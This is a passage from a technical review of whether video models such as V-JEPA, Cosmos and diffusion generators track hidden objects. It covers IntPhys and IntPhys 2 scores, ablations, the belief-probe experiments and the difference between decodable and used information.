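- For matched pairs the average works better. On IntPhys permanence, the impossible video's average surprise was only 0.008 higher than its partner's, on values of about 0.56. But the partner was the same scene, so almost everything else cancelled, and the difference was consistent enough to classify nearly every pair.
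- For single videos the maximum works better. Average surprise varied between scenes by more than the effect of the violation, with means of 0.57 and 0.56 and standard deviations of 0.012 and 0.016. The maximum picks out the most surprising moment and gave means of 0.61 and 0.577.

Riochet and colleagues defined an error measure for each task. Relative error counts the matched sets in which a model rates the impossible videos as more plausible than the possible ones. Absolute error compares every possible video with every impossible one across the whole test, so a model can rate an impossible video as more plausible because its scene is simpler. People who watch clips one at a time are doing the task that absolute error measures.

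Averaging surprise over the whole picture can hide a violation or give a false sign of one. Xu and Cai marked where and when the evidence of a violation appeared and measured surprise only there. They used 150 pairs from Physical Concepts, a dataset that accompanied PLATO, a model with separate representations of objects. They tested a V-JEPA video model early in its training on recordings from infants' head cameras. The local and whole-picture scores were both right on 47 pairs and both wrong on 60. Only the local score was right on 24 pairs, and only the whole-picture score on 19. The two agreed more by the end of training, on about 89% of pairs. On the continuity pairs, though, the score of a V-JEPA trained on similar recordings fell from about 80% to 54% when surprise was measured only locally, which suggests that much of the original score came from other parts of the picture.

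### Scores on IntPhys

Riochet and colleagues tested two small networks of their own that predicted outlines of objects instead of pixels, because pixel predictions had failed to produce convincing motion. On permanence, the better network got 9% of the matched sets wrong when the violation was in plain view and 49% when it was hidden. Predicting 35 frames ahead instead of 5 didn't help, with an error of 52% on hidden violations. Two years later, *Occlusion resistant learning of intuitive physics from videos* (Riochet, Sivic and colleagues, 2020) reduced the error on hidden permanence violations to 19% with a system that received ready-made outlines of objects. The system still struggled when an object jumped to another place behind a screen.

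V-JEPA learns from ordinary video, without object outlines or training on the test scenes. On the public part of IntPhys, it identified the impossible video in 98% of pairs. On the private test set, which has 3,600 videos per property, its error for permanence was 0.28% overall and 0.56% for hidden violations. These results are the strongest evidence from this kind of test that models track hidden objects, and success on the visible violations alone can't explain them.

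The same model did much worse on single videos. Its error on hidden permanence violations was 28.1%, close to the 30% error of people Riochet and colleagues had recruited online. When an object jumped while behind a screen, the model's error was 43.9% and the people's was 47%, both close to chance.

V-JEPA matches people here, but the human scores are a weak baseline. Each participant rated 40 clips in about seven minutes for a dollar, and participants missed 18% of permanence violations even when these happened in plain view. Riochet and colleagues attribute such errors to limited attention. IntPhys 2 later showed that with a more careful procedure, people do far better, even on harder clips.

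Garrido and colleagues also broke down the results by property, comparing five copies of a smaller V-JEPA with 20 untrained networks. An untrained network has learned nothing about objects, so if it scores above 50%, the clips must contain some other clue. The table shows the percentage of pairs classified correctly for the properties on which training made a reliable difference.

| Property | Test | V-JEPA | Untrained |
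|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence | IntPhys | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| Permanence | InfLevel-lab | 72.1 | 52.5 |
| Permanence | GRASP | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| Continuity | IntPhys | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| Continuity | GRASP | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| Shape constancy | IntPhys | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| Support | GRASP | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| Gravity | GRASP | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| Inertia | GRASP | 62.0 | 54.3 |

Only the first three rows test permanence. The continuity and shape tests also require a model to track a hidden object when the change happens behind a screen. The support, gravity and inertia tests cover other physics, so the highest score in the table, 98.1%, is not evidence about hidden objects. Training made no reliable difference for colour constancy, solidity or collisions on GRASP, so V-JEPA did worst where one object acts on another.

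InfLevel-lab's permanence result is valuable because the footage is real. The benchmark also tests gravity and solidity, but these tests depend on an earlier clip. That clip shows, for example, whether a cup has a bottom, and the model has to remember this when an object drops into the cup. V-JEPA did no better than an untrained network on either test, which is unsurprising because its windows are too short to include the earlier clip. When Garrido and colleagues relabelled the videos as if every cup had a bottom, V-JEPA's scores rose considerably, but the untrained networks' scores rose too. An object that falls through the cup also bounces on the table, so the possible and impossible videos were no longer equally hard to predict. The 72.1% for permanence is therefore the InfLevel result to rely on.

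### What the ablations show

To find out what produced these scores, Garrido and colleagues changed one part of V-JEPA's training at a time and repeated the IntPhys test.

The choice of which patches to hide in training mattered little. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks lowered the score by about 5 percentage points, compared with about 20 points on ordinary video classification. Also hiding the end of each clip, which makes training more like the test, gave slightly worse results. Model size mattered somewhat more, but a model with only 115 million parameters was still right more than 85% of the time.

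The choice of videos mattered most. A model trained only on short clips of people handling objects scored close to chance. Training on clips of human activities worked better, and training on instructional videos worked best. The instructional set is much larger, at 15 years of footage, so Garrido and colleagues cut it down. With only 128 hours, the model still got more than 70% of pairs right for every property. They present this as evidence that a system needs no built-in knowledge of objects to learn these regularities, and that a week of unique video is enough. However, this isn't comparable to a week of an infant's experience. They kept the total amount of training constant at the equivalent of 30 years of video, so V-JEPA went through the 128 hours about 2,000 times.

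They also conclude that predicting in a learned feature space is decisive, since VideoMAEv2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the open-weights model Qwen2-VL scored only slightly above untrained networks. Later results from Bordes and colleagues weaken this conclusion. Cosmos, which they class as a pixel predictor because it predicts compressed codes meant to reproduce the picture, scored 85.4% on IntPhys. V-JEPA 2 scored 87.2%, well below its predecessor and hardly better than Cosmos. VideoMAEv2, the only pixel predictor in the original comparison, learns to fill in gaps, whereas Cosmos learns to predict what comes next. That difference could matter as much as whether a model predicts features or pixels.

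A model's score also depends on which encoder layers supply the features. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports that a V-JEPA 2 predictor does best on the IntPhys surprise test with features from the encoder's middle layers, and worse with those from the final layers. V-JEPA 2's lower score may therefore understate what its encoder retains.

### Diffusion generators

Most of the physics in LikePhys does not involve hidden objects. Yuan and colleagues rendered possible and impossible versions of twelve kinds of scene, including colliding balls, draped cloth, running water and moving shadows. The impossible versions include a ball that bounces higher than the point it fell from and a shadow with no object to cast it. Twelve generators had average errors between 43.6% and 60.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Larger models did better, and most models improved with more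 frames. The ranking agreed moderately with people's ratings of how physically realistic the generators' own videos looked (rank correlation 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement).

In a smaller test, Yuan and colleagues ran nine generators on the public IntPhys clips. On the permanence block, the text-to-video model Hunyuan got 30.0% of comparisons wrong. The other eight had error rates between 43.3% and 59.2%, most of them within a few points of guessing. A model could match Hunyuan's score by noticing most of the violations in plain view and guessing on the rest. Yuan and colleagues don't report visible and hidden violations separately, so even the best score doesn't establish that a diffusion generator keeps track of a hidden object.

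The other generators' lower scores do not prove that they lose track of the hidden object, either. The denoising loss covers every part of every frame, so a small object may have little effect on it. V-JEPA's 98% also comes from a different scoring rule, and the LikePhys rule can penalise a model that tracks the object perfectly well, as the worked example showed.

### IntPhys 2

After V-JEPA scored nearly perfectly on IntPhys, Bordes and colleagues built a harder successor, IntPhys 2. It has 1,416 videos of about 10 seconds each, in photorealistic scenes with moving shadows and detailed backgrounds. It keeps the sets of four and covers permanence, immutability (objects don't change), continuity and solidity. Every violation happens while the object is out of view, either because something covers it or because the camera has turned away. Objects stay hidden longer than in the earlier benchmarks.

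After watching 10 example clips of possible events, people rated the test clips one at a time on a scale from "completely implausible" to "very plausible". The majority verdict of three people was right for 96.4% of the main set and 92.4% of a held-out set whose answers Bordes and colleagues keep private. The table compares these results with the models' accuracy, in percent. The two columns on the right cover the permanence scenes of the main set.

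| | IntPhys, all properties | IntPhys 2, main | IntPhys 2, held-out | Permanence, fixed camera | Permanence, moving camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 | 63.5 | 67.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 | 59.6 | 57.4 |
| Cosmos 4B | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 | 51.9 | 41.2 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 63.5 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 | 64.4 | 58.8 |
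| GPT-4o | – | 53.8 | 53.2 | 59.6 | 58.8 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 | 100.0 | 99.3 |

The comparison with people favours the predictive models, because the models received matched pairs while people judged each clip alone. On single clips, these models scored even closer to 50%. The scores for the main set are also the best of about a dozen runs with different settings.

V-JEPA's permanence scores are a partial exception, at 63.5% with a fixed camera and 67.7% with a moving one. The main set has 506 pairs, split across four properties and two kinds of camera, so each group has only about 63. A model that guessed on 63 pairs would typically score about 6 points above or below 50%, and choosing the best run raises its score further. V-JEPA's moving-camera result is large enough to suggest that it retains something about the hidden object. However, VideoMAEv2 also scores 63.5% with a fixed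 camera but exactly 50% with a moving one, so individual scores in this table are weak evidence.

The steep fall from IntPhys has several possible causes, and Bordes and colleagues point mainly to memory. A model that takes 16 frames must sample a 10-second video at fewer than two frames a second to cover all of it. If the frames are closer together, the object may disappear before the window begins, so the model never sees it, and its score doesn't show what it would do with a longer window. Complicated scenery could also be a cause. IntPhys 2 has no violations in plain view, so its scores can't show whether a model would have noticed the same violation in the open. A chance score on IntPhys 2 is therefore weaker evidence against permanence than the 49% error of Riochet and colleagues' network on hidden violations, because that network caught most of the visible ones.

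The language models' scores also changed with the wording of the question, and most of these models did worse when they received more frames. Bordes and colleagues tested systems from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so these scores are weak evidence about the multimodal models that have replaced them.

### Would different training data help?

Infants learn about hidden objects from far less footage than V-JEPA 2 gets, but the footage is of a different kind. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, tested whether this difference explains the poor results on IntPhys 2. They trained a V-JEPA on SAYCam, which contains 472 hours of video from cameras that three children wore on their heads between the ages of 6 and 32 months. They then compared it with three other models on the main set of IntPhys 2:

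| Model | Training video | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam, 472 hours | 50% |
| VideoMAE | SAYCam | 53% |
| V-JEPA | instructional videos, 128 hours | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | mostly internet video, over 1.7 million hours | 52% |

Neither visual data from a child's point of view nor a much larger collection made a noticeable difference. Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of visual data may not be enough, and that models may also need different architectures or information about an agent's own movements and actions.

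The "may" is appropriate because all four models score close to chance, and a test that every model fails can't show which training data is better. The third model is one of Garrido and colleagues' networks trained on 128 hours of video, which got more than 70% of pairs right for every property on IntPhys, so an easier test might have shown differences between the training sets. Su and colleagues also acknowledge that SAYCam is much smaller than what a child sees. Their own model was trained for 12,000 steps, compared with 60,000 for the original V-JEPA. The results do show that switching the training data to a few hundred hours of children's video doesn't bring this architecture up to human level on IntPhys 2.

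The scoring may also be part of the problem. When Su and colleagues plotted surprise over time, the curves for possible and impossible videos were almost identical, even for a pair that every V-JEPA model had classified correctly. They warn that the average is very sensitive to noise under these conditions. They measured 52% accuracy for V-JEPA 2, while Bordes and colleagues reported 57.5% for a V-JEPA 2 model of the same size class on the same set, so the settings can change a score by several points.

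### Later scores on IntPhys 2

Several papers from 2026 replaced surprise with a probe trained to tell possible from impossible videos. Such a probe can rely on cues unrelated to physics, so researchers have to test it on scenes outside its training data.

Hristov and colleagues did this with a linear probe. The probe was right 57.9% of the time with features from V-JEPA 2 (95% confidence interval 54.2 to 61.8), 49.2% with features from VideoMAEv2, and 50.0% with simple statistics of colour and frame-to-frame change. These figures include copies of the clips with altered colours or brightness. On the unaltered clips alone, V-JEPA 2 scored 54.8%, and its lead over the simple statistics was no longer reliable. A probe on the same features correctly identified a clip's alteration 97.7% of the time, so the features retained the appearance of the scene.

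*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports higher scores for probes on single videos, roughly 55% to 68% across the four properties. On these probes, the diffusion generators did about as well as the feature encoders, scoring slightly higher on solidity but lower on whether objects stay unchanged. All of these models scored much higher on the original IntPhys and on InfLevel.

The choice of probe can matter more than the choice of model. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), a linear probe on V-JEPA 2 scored 41.2%, and a probe that could combine information across time scored 78.4%. Shuffling the frames lowered the second score by 23.5 points, so that probe relied on the order of events. With only a single frame, it scored 17.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so these results can't be compared directly with the other scores,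 including the 96.4% for people. The more powerful probe may also have done some of the tracking itself.

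## What remains inside a model once an object is hidden?

A surprise score depends on frames that show how the scene turned out, so it gives only indirect evidence of what a model predicted while the ball was out of sight. Xie and Alanwar measured that prediction directly in V-JEPA 2, with its weights frozen, in steps of about a quarter of a second. They began with filmed magic tricks, where V-JEPA 2's prediction errors didn't rise at the moments that surprised people. They couldn't tell whether the model had no expectation or their measure had missed it, so they built a test of the model's prediction for the hidden region.

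### The belief probe

Xie and Alanwar call their test a belief probe, although its main version involves no trained classifier. Since V-JEPA 2's predictor fills in the features of any missing blocks, a tester can hide a ball by deleting the blocks it passes through, without putting a screen in the picture. The test has four steps:

1. Render two worlds. In both, a ball rolls along a straight row at constant speed. Halfway through the clip it either carries on or vanishes. The two worlds are identical until then, and afterwards they differ only in the band along which the ball travels.
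2. Delete the band. The encoder receives 32 frames, beginning about half a second before the halfway point, but without the band's blocks from that point on. What remains is the same in both worlds.
3. Predict the missing part. The predictor outputs features $\hat{z}$ for the deleted blocks.
4. Compare. The encoder processes each complete world, with nothing deleted, which gives the features $z_{\text{present}}$ and $z_{\text{absent}}$ for the same blocks. If $\hat{z}$ is closer to $z_{\text{present}}$, the scene counts as "present".

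The comparison covers only the blocks around the ball's expected position, and Xie and Alanwar repeat it for every pair of frames, or every 0.27 seconds. They combine four ball sizes, three numbers of distractors (zero, two or four moving rectangles) and five random seeds, which gives 60 scenes for each time point.

P(present) is the share of the 60 scenes that count as present. It isn't a probability inside the model. To record how close each decision was, Xie and Alanwar also compute a signed distance:

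$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat{z} - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert_1 - \lVert \hat{z} - z_{\text{present}} \rVert_1}{\lVert z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert_1}$$

This is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the world with the ball, −1 if it matches the world without it, and 0 if it is equally far from both.

In one variant, the ball stops four frames before the band disappears, so the model has to remember the ball but doesn't have to work out where it has gone. In another, an opaque box closes over the ball and either stays still or moves along the row. The box opens after 0.53 to 2.93 seconds, and the test compares the predictions for the box's interior at that moment.

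A model without memory wouldn't score 0.5 on this test. If it filled the gap with background, it would score close to zero, but it might also lean towards "present" for reasons unrelated to the ball. Xie and Alanwar therefore use several comparisons:

- Never rendered: they delete the same blocks from a scene that never contained a ball.
- Never-shown box: the box closes and opens, but no ball ever went in.
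- Exit: a ball on the same row leaves the frame just as the band disappears or the box closes. A model that only registers that there was a ball somewhere would give the same answer here as in the main test.
- Copy of the last view: they replace the prediction with the encoder's features from the last visible step. This is what a model would score if it simply froze the picture.

### Results for V-JEPA 2

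Xie and Alanwar tested three sizes of Meta's V-JEPA 2: ViT-L, ViT-H and ViT-g, from smallest to largest. The table gives P(present) for ViT-H by the number of seconds since the ball was last visible.

| | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 1.07 | 2.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Moving, never rendered | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Moving, copy of last view | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
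| Stationary ball | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Stationary, never rendered | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Stationary, copy of last view | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

For the moving ball, P(present) falls from 0.92 to 0.00 in a single step. The 0.92 is less impressive than it looks, because P(present) is 0.30 at that same moment when no ball was ever there.

With ViT-H, a stationary ball counts as present in an average of 41% of scenes from 0.53 seconds on. That is above the control, which reaches at most 7%, but well below a frozen copy of the last view, which averages 97–98%. ViT-L and ViT-g lose a moving ball as quickly as ViT-H does and keep a stationary one in only 16% and 13% of scenes, respectively. The size of the ball makes little difference when it is moving.

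The copy also scores well on the moving ball for about a second, presumably because a slow ball still overlaps its last visible position, so a high early score would not have proved that a model was tracking the ball. In the three-way comparison (ball moving, static or gone), ViT-H's prediction was closest to the world with no ball in 60–97% of decisions from 0.8 seconds on. The model behaved like the predictor described in the first section that fills the gap from its surroundings, not like those that copy or track.

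Another result supports the same conclusion. V-JEPA 2's predictor can use later frames as well as earlier ones, so Xie and Alanwar left the last four frames of the band visible, showing the ball. An observer who knew that the ball went in at one end and was later at the other could fill in the path between. For ViT-H, revealing the ball changed P(present) only at the step next to the reveal, where it rose from 0.00 to 0.15.

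### The trace that remains

The prediction still depends on whether a ball rolled in, so the drop from 0.92 to 0.00 does not mean that all information about the ball has disappeared. The signed distance $e$ moves only from +0.014 to −0.030, while in scenes where no ball was ever rendered it is −0.094 at the same moment. Xie and Alanwar found a reliable difference between the two kinds of scene at every step up to 3.47 seconds.

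It is hard to tell from $e$ how much of the ball remains, because any inaccuracy in the prediction pulls $e$ towards zero. Even the copy of the last view, which counts as present in 98% of scenes at 0 seconds, has an $e$ of only +0.105. Xie and Alanwar therefore also measured how far the prediction lies along the line from one world to the other, using features averaged over the region:

$$\alpha = \frac{\langle \hat{z} - z_{\text{absent}},\ z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}} \rangle}{\lVert z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert^2}$$

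An $\alpha$ of 0 corresponds to the world without the ball and 1 to the world with it, and errors in other directions don't count. After 0.53 seconds, $\alpha$ is 0.43 for the moving ball, 0.14 for the never-rendered control and 0.87 for the copy. Measured above the control, the moving ball's trace is therefore (0.43 − 0.14)/(0.87 − 0.14), or about 40% of the copy's. The moving ball's $\alpha$ falls slowly, to 0.33 after 2.93 seconds. For a ball that left the frame, $\alpha$ is 0.15 to 0.19, so the trace isn't just a sign that the scene once contained a ball.

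For the moving ball, $\alpha$ stays below the halfway point after the first step, so the decision can be "absent" almost every time even though information about the ball survives. For the stationary ball, $\alpha$ is between 0.44 and 0.57, and the decisions are split.

V-JEPA's training loss, which is based on absolute error, could widen this gap between decision and trace. Suppose a feature is 1 if the ball is there and 0 if it isn't, and the chance of a ball is 40%. The guess with the lowest expected absolute error is 0, not 0.4, because the ball is more likely to be absent. An ideal predictor would therefore output 0 whether it gave the ball a 40% chance or no chance at all, so a P(present) of 0.00 doesn't show that the model has ruled the ball out. But the ball in these scenes rolls steadily with nothing in its way, so even 40% would be much too low.

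Xie and Alanwar treat the decision as their main result, because it is what another system would get from the predictor's output. They acknowledge that they had to choose whether to count the decision or the trace as permanence. Testing a predictor whose correct probabilities are known would show how each measure relates to belief, but they haven't run that test.

### A ball in a closed box

The predictor might lose the ball because the encoder never passed on information about it. To check, Xie and Alanwar trained a logistic-regression probe on the encoder's features. It detected a visible ball perfectly, even one with a radius of 4 pixels. When an opaque box closed over the ball and moved away, the features of the closed box alone revealed whether the ball was inside, with 91–100% accuracy for the remaining 3.5 seconds of the clip.

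The closed box looks the same with or without a ball inside, but the encoder's features for it can still differ. The encoder processes all the frames in a window together, so each block's features can draw on any other block, including those that show the ball going in. This mechanism doesn't carry memory from one window to the next.

The predictor made little use of this information. With a moving box, P(present) at the opening was 0.05 after 0.53 seconds, 0.02 after 1.07 seconds and 0.00 after that. With a stationary box, it never exceeded 0.17.

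This comparison could be unfair, since it used a trained classifier on the encoder's features but a simple distance rule on the predictor's output. Xie and Alanwar then applied the classifier trained on the encoder's features to the predictor's output for the same region. It detected the ball in 2% of scenes after 0.53 seconds and in none after longer delays. But when they trained a new classifier on the predictor's output, it distinguished scenes with a ball in the box from either control with 99–100% accuracy.

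Both results can be true because the two classifiers have different decision boundaries. After 0.53 seconds, $\alpha$ averages 0.35 if the ball is in the box, 0.23 if the box never contained one and 0.26 if the ball left the frame. A rule that requires 0.5 would give "no ball" in all three cases. A rule with its threshold at 0.30 could separate the first case from the other two, as long as individual scenes don't vary much around these averages. The actual classifiers combine many features, but the principle is the same. The prediction varies with what happened to the ball, but it still looks like an empty box even when the ball is inside, so a planner that took it as a description of the scene would plan for an empty box.

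After brief further training of the predictor alone, its predictions placed the ball in the box, which also suggests that the encoder was already supplying the necessary information.

But with real hands, the encoder loses the object too. Xie and Alanwar took first-person videos of a hand closing and reopening, and added a coin to the open palm. A classifier could detect the coin from the encoder's features of the hand with 75–89% accuracy while the palm was open, but with only 56–59% once the hand had closed (chance is 50%). The gap between encoder and predictor may therefore be specific to simple scenes with rigid boxes.

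### When most of the frame is missing

V-JEPA 2 never trained on exactly this task. Its training masks hide the same regions in every frame and cover about 90% of the picture. The belief probe hides only the band, starting midway through the clip, and leaves everything else visible.

Xie and Alanwar repeated the test in a form closer to training. They removed the block ahead of the ball from every frame and showed the ball approaching it for 2.1 seconds. ViT-H's P(present) was 0.52 one step after the ball went in and at most 0.30 after that. They then also removed a random 90% of the rest of the picture, leaving only the ball's approach intact. With this change, ViT-H's P(present) stayed between 0.87 and 1.00 for 1.1 seconds before falling to 0.27. The control was 0.70 in the first step and at most 0.02 after that. ViT-L and ViT-g didn't improve, scoring 0.12 and 0.18 one step after the ball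 went in.

Xie and Alanwar suggest that the predictor fills the gap from neighbouring blocks in the same frame when the surroundings are visible, and that ViT-H uses the ball's past only when few of those blocks are left. They haven't shown that this is the cause. But the result shows that losing the ball within 0.3 seconds isn't a fixed limit of ViT-H, since the same weights retain it for longer when the rest of the input changes.

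The version with 90% of the input missing is arguably the fair test of V-JEPA 2, because it is closest to what the model learned to do. It may therefore be wrong to call ViT-H incapable of retaining a hidden object. This matters less for practical use, because a robot's camera normally captures the whole picture. Also, 1.1 seconds would still be too short for the ball in the first section, which spends 3 seconds behind its screen.

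### VideoMAE and Cosmos

Xie and Alanwar ran corresponding tests on two other kinds of model. The first version of the VideoMAE test wrongly detected the largest ball in 73–100% of scenes where it had never been visible. VideoMAE learns to predict pixels that have been rescaled within each patch, which removes a plain ball's colour. Using a ball with a checked pattern solved the problem. In the corrected test, the large VideoMAE model retained information about the largest ball for about 0.3 seconds and about the smaller ones for less time or not at all. Two smaller versions of the model retained almost nothing.

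Xie and Alanwar gave the box scenes to the next-token model Cosmos-Predict1-4B and compared the probability it assigned to two continuations, one in which the box opens to show the ball and one in which it is empty. A ball is harder to predict than an empty box, so they subtracted the same comparison for a control scene:

$$\text{memory} = \left[\log \frac{P(\text{ball})}{P(\text{no ball})}\right]_{\text{ball in box}} - \left[\log \frac{P(\text{ball})}{P(\text{no ball})}\right]_{\text{control}}$$

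The table gives averages over 30 scenes, in natural-log units. The last column gives the share of scenes with a positive memory score against the exit control.

| Box | Seconds hidden | Against never-shown box | Against exit | Positive against exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 1.07 | +35.8 | +20.7 | 97% |
| Stationary | 2.13 | +38.7 | +18.7 | 87% |
| Moving | 1.07 | +20.1 | −2.7 | 53% |
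| Moving | 2.13 | +18.2 | −10.3 | 23% |

Cosmos keeps predicting a ball in a stationary box for over 2 seconds, but V-JEPA 2 doesn't. When the box moves, Cosmos predicts that a ball will turn up somewhere, but doesn't connect it to the box that carried it away. It predicts a ball in the moving box more strongly if the box held one than if it never did, but a ball that rolled out of the frame strengthens that prediction at least as much. Without this exit control, the first comparison would have looked like evidence of containment.

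The negative score after 2.13 seconds is statistically reliable, but Xie and Alanwar cannot explain it. They also ran Cosmos at a lower resolution than it was trained on and used their own reconstruction of its code, so they draw only narrow conclusions from this test.

### Magic tricks

Magic tricks are designed to violate adults' expectations, and researchers have published collections of filmed tricks with viewers' ratings of surprise. Xie and Alanwar tested V-JEPA 2 on three such collections, one of which has 99 moments that viewers rated as surprising. They tried six measures, including the prediction error over the whole picture, the error around the hands and the error with the effect of motion removed. None matched the surprising moments better than the amount of motion in the picture did. The belief probe, applied to hands that close and reopen, did no better than chance.

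This is weak evidence about object permanence, because these measures could easily have missed any expectation V-JEPA 2 had about hidden objects. Only 3 of the 99 surprising moments came within a second of a hand reopening that the software could detect, so the probe rarely measured what surprised the viewers. The objects in these tricks also stay hidden for a long time, a median of 1.5 seconds in one collection and 3 seconds in another, according to labels from a language model that nobody checked by hand.

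### How far the results reach

The belief-probe results come from one preprint, and no independent group has replicated them yet. Apart from the hands and the magic tricks, the tests of the released models all use a single renderer, one row, one speed and rigid boxes. Xie and Alanwar haven't run the test with two worlds on real footage of objects passing behind things.

The tested models are also not the latest. Xie and Alanwar didn't test V-JEPA 2.1, the newer Cosmos models, any diffusion generator, or the version of V-JEPA 2 that plans robot actions. They also didn't test a model with a built-in memory, which would have shown what score to expect from a system that retains information about the hidden ball. The copy of the last view partly fills this gap for stationary balls, since it shows that the test can detect a ball when the features contain information about it.

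They used a language model to help design the experiments and write the code, and they report correcting several errors in that code, including a first version of the Cosmos test that scored the video after the ball had reappeared. This is a good reason to replicate the work, although the careful controls make a simple artefact less likely. The main result for V-JEPA 2 also doesn't depend on small differences, because the moving-ball and closed-box tests fail at all three model sizes when most of the frame is visible.

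### Other evidence of physics inside video models

Other researchers have found plenty of information about physics inside video models, mostly with classifiers that tell possible clips from impossible ones. These classifiers receive features from the whole clip, including when the ball reappears, so they can succeed by detecting a mismatch visible at that point, without showing where the model represented the ball while it was hidden.

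*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph et al., ICML 2026) trained such classifiers on every layer of V-JEPA 2's encoder. On IntPhys, accuracy was near 50% in the early layers, rose to 85–95% about a third of the way through and fell again towards the output. Permanence followed the same pattern as the other properties. The rise was much smaller in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), which reports 69.8% at the first layer and a maximum of 70.1% five layers later.

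Joseph and colleagues also stopped blocks in these layers from exchanging information with blocks close to them in time. Accuracy on IntPhys fell from 78.3% to 51.9%, while accuracy on classifying still images fell only from 33.7% to 30.3%. These exchanges are therefore needed to build the signal that the classifier uses. But they still measured a classifier's accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether V-JEPA 2's predictor uses that signal.

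They also found that the features that reveal whether a clip is possible barely overlap with those that reveal which way an object is moving. A model can therefore encode that a clip is impossible without using one shared record of where the ball is going. To change the direction that a classifier read from the features, they had to change dozens of dimensions together. Changing all of them left an error of under half a degree, while changing only one left an error of more than 80 degrees. If the model stores hidden positions in a similar way, no single number inside it will encode where the ball is.

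In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo and colleagues counted an IntPhys 2 scene as correct only if both possible clips scored higher than both impossible ones. Random scores achieve this in one scene out of six, which explains why their V-JEPA 2 probe scored only 17.7% with a single frame. With a linear probe, the diffusion generator LTX-Video scored 49.7% and VideoMAE 31.4%. A probe that could combine information across time reversed the ranking, with VideoMAE scoring 73.9% from the same layer as before and LTX-Video 48.4%.

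When Punzo and colleagues trained the stronger probe on shuffled labels, its scores fell to between 8% and 20%, so it wasn't simply memorising the clips. But putting the frames in random order did not change the score for V-JEPA 2.1. If an object is present in some unobstructed frames and missing from others, a probe can detect that inconsistency whatever the order of the frames.

In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of diffusion generators. A generator starts from noise, so it has no activations for an existing video. To obtain them, the team ran the generation process backwards, from a real clip to noise. Probes on the generator WAN correctly classified 81.3% of single videos from IntPhys and InfLevel, compared with 71.4% for one version of V-JEPA 2. These figures are averages over all layers, which lowers the score of an encoder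 whose early layers are close to chance. The two kinds of model may be much closer at their best layers. WAN's best layer reached 88.9%, which is within the range that Joseph and colleagues report for V-JEPA 2 on IntPhys.

Esmati and colleagues also added noise to one layer of WAN at a time while it generated a video, then used their probes to rate the video's plausibility. Noise in layers 3 to 5 lowered the rating most, although plausibility was easiest to read from layer 22. This suggests that the layer where a property is easiest to read isn't necessarily the one where changes have the most effect. The evidence is indirect, because noise in an early layer passes through every later layer and can damage the picture in many ways.

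### Decodable information and used information

Esmati and colleagues conclude that generators "know more than they show". Part of their argument is that WAN must create information about plausibility itself, because a linear probe found none in the compressed video that WAN receives. Ghorbani (2026) disputes this in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*. He calculated how much each part of the compressed video changes from one frame to the next, and a linear probe given these numbers picked out the impossible video in 78% of IntPhys pairs. The compressed video therefore already contained the information, but in a form that a linear probe couldn't read directly.

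It had to be there, by a basic result of information theory. If $Y$ is whether the clip is possible, $X$ is the compressed video and $f(X)$ is anything computed from it, then

$$I(Y; f(X)) \le I(Y; X)$$

where $I$ is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. A network can make a fact easier to read, but it can't add information about the clip that its input lacks. This also applies to the ball in the box. V-JEPA 2's encoder didn't discover what was in the box, because earlier frames had shown the ball going in. It copied that information to the features of the closed box, in a form that a simple classifier could use.

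Ghorbani also tested whether generators of human movement encode physical knowledge that their output doesn't show. At each step, he applied equally well-tuned probes to the model's internal layers and to its current estimate of the finished movement. Adding the layers improved the score by at most 0.01 for balance and time in the air. For how fast a jumping body falls, the layers added about 0.08 to the share of variance explained early on, but this advantage faded as the movement took shape. So most of the apparent hidden knowledge came from probing the output less carefully than the layers. These models involve no hidden objects, but the same mistake is possible in a test of object permanence. Xie and Alanwar guarded against it by training a classifier on the predictor's output as well.

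Three claims about a hidden ball are therefore easy to confuse:

- The features contain the information if any calculation at all could recover the ball's presence from them.
- The information is decodable if a particular kind of probe can recover it. A better probe may succeed where a simple one fails.
- The model uses the information if changing it would change the prediction.

Testing the third claim requires an experiment on the model itself. A researcher could take a clip in which the ball goes into the box and replace only the features of the closed box with those of a box that never held a ball. If the prediction for the opening box stayed the same, the predictor would be ignoring the box's features, however well a classifier could read them. Xie and Alanwar changed what the clip showed but did not swap features. They found that whether a ball went in has a very small effect on the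 prediction, shifting $e$ by 0.008 after 0.53 seconds, on a scale from −1 to 1. Their results don't show whether that effect comes from the closed box or from the earlier frames in which the ball is visible.

V-JEPA's predictor only has to use the encoder information that reduces its error on the regions missing during training. If the surroundings in the same frame are usually enough to fill a gap, the predictor gains little by learning to use earlier frames, such as those showing what went into a box two seconds before. The encoder may still carry that information, because its features have to support predictions about many different regions. ViT-H's result with 90% of the picture missing fits this account, since that model uses information about the ball from earlier frames when the surroundings aren't enough.

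## Do video generators keep events going out of view?

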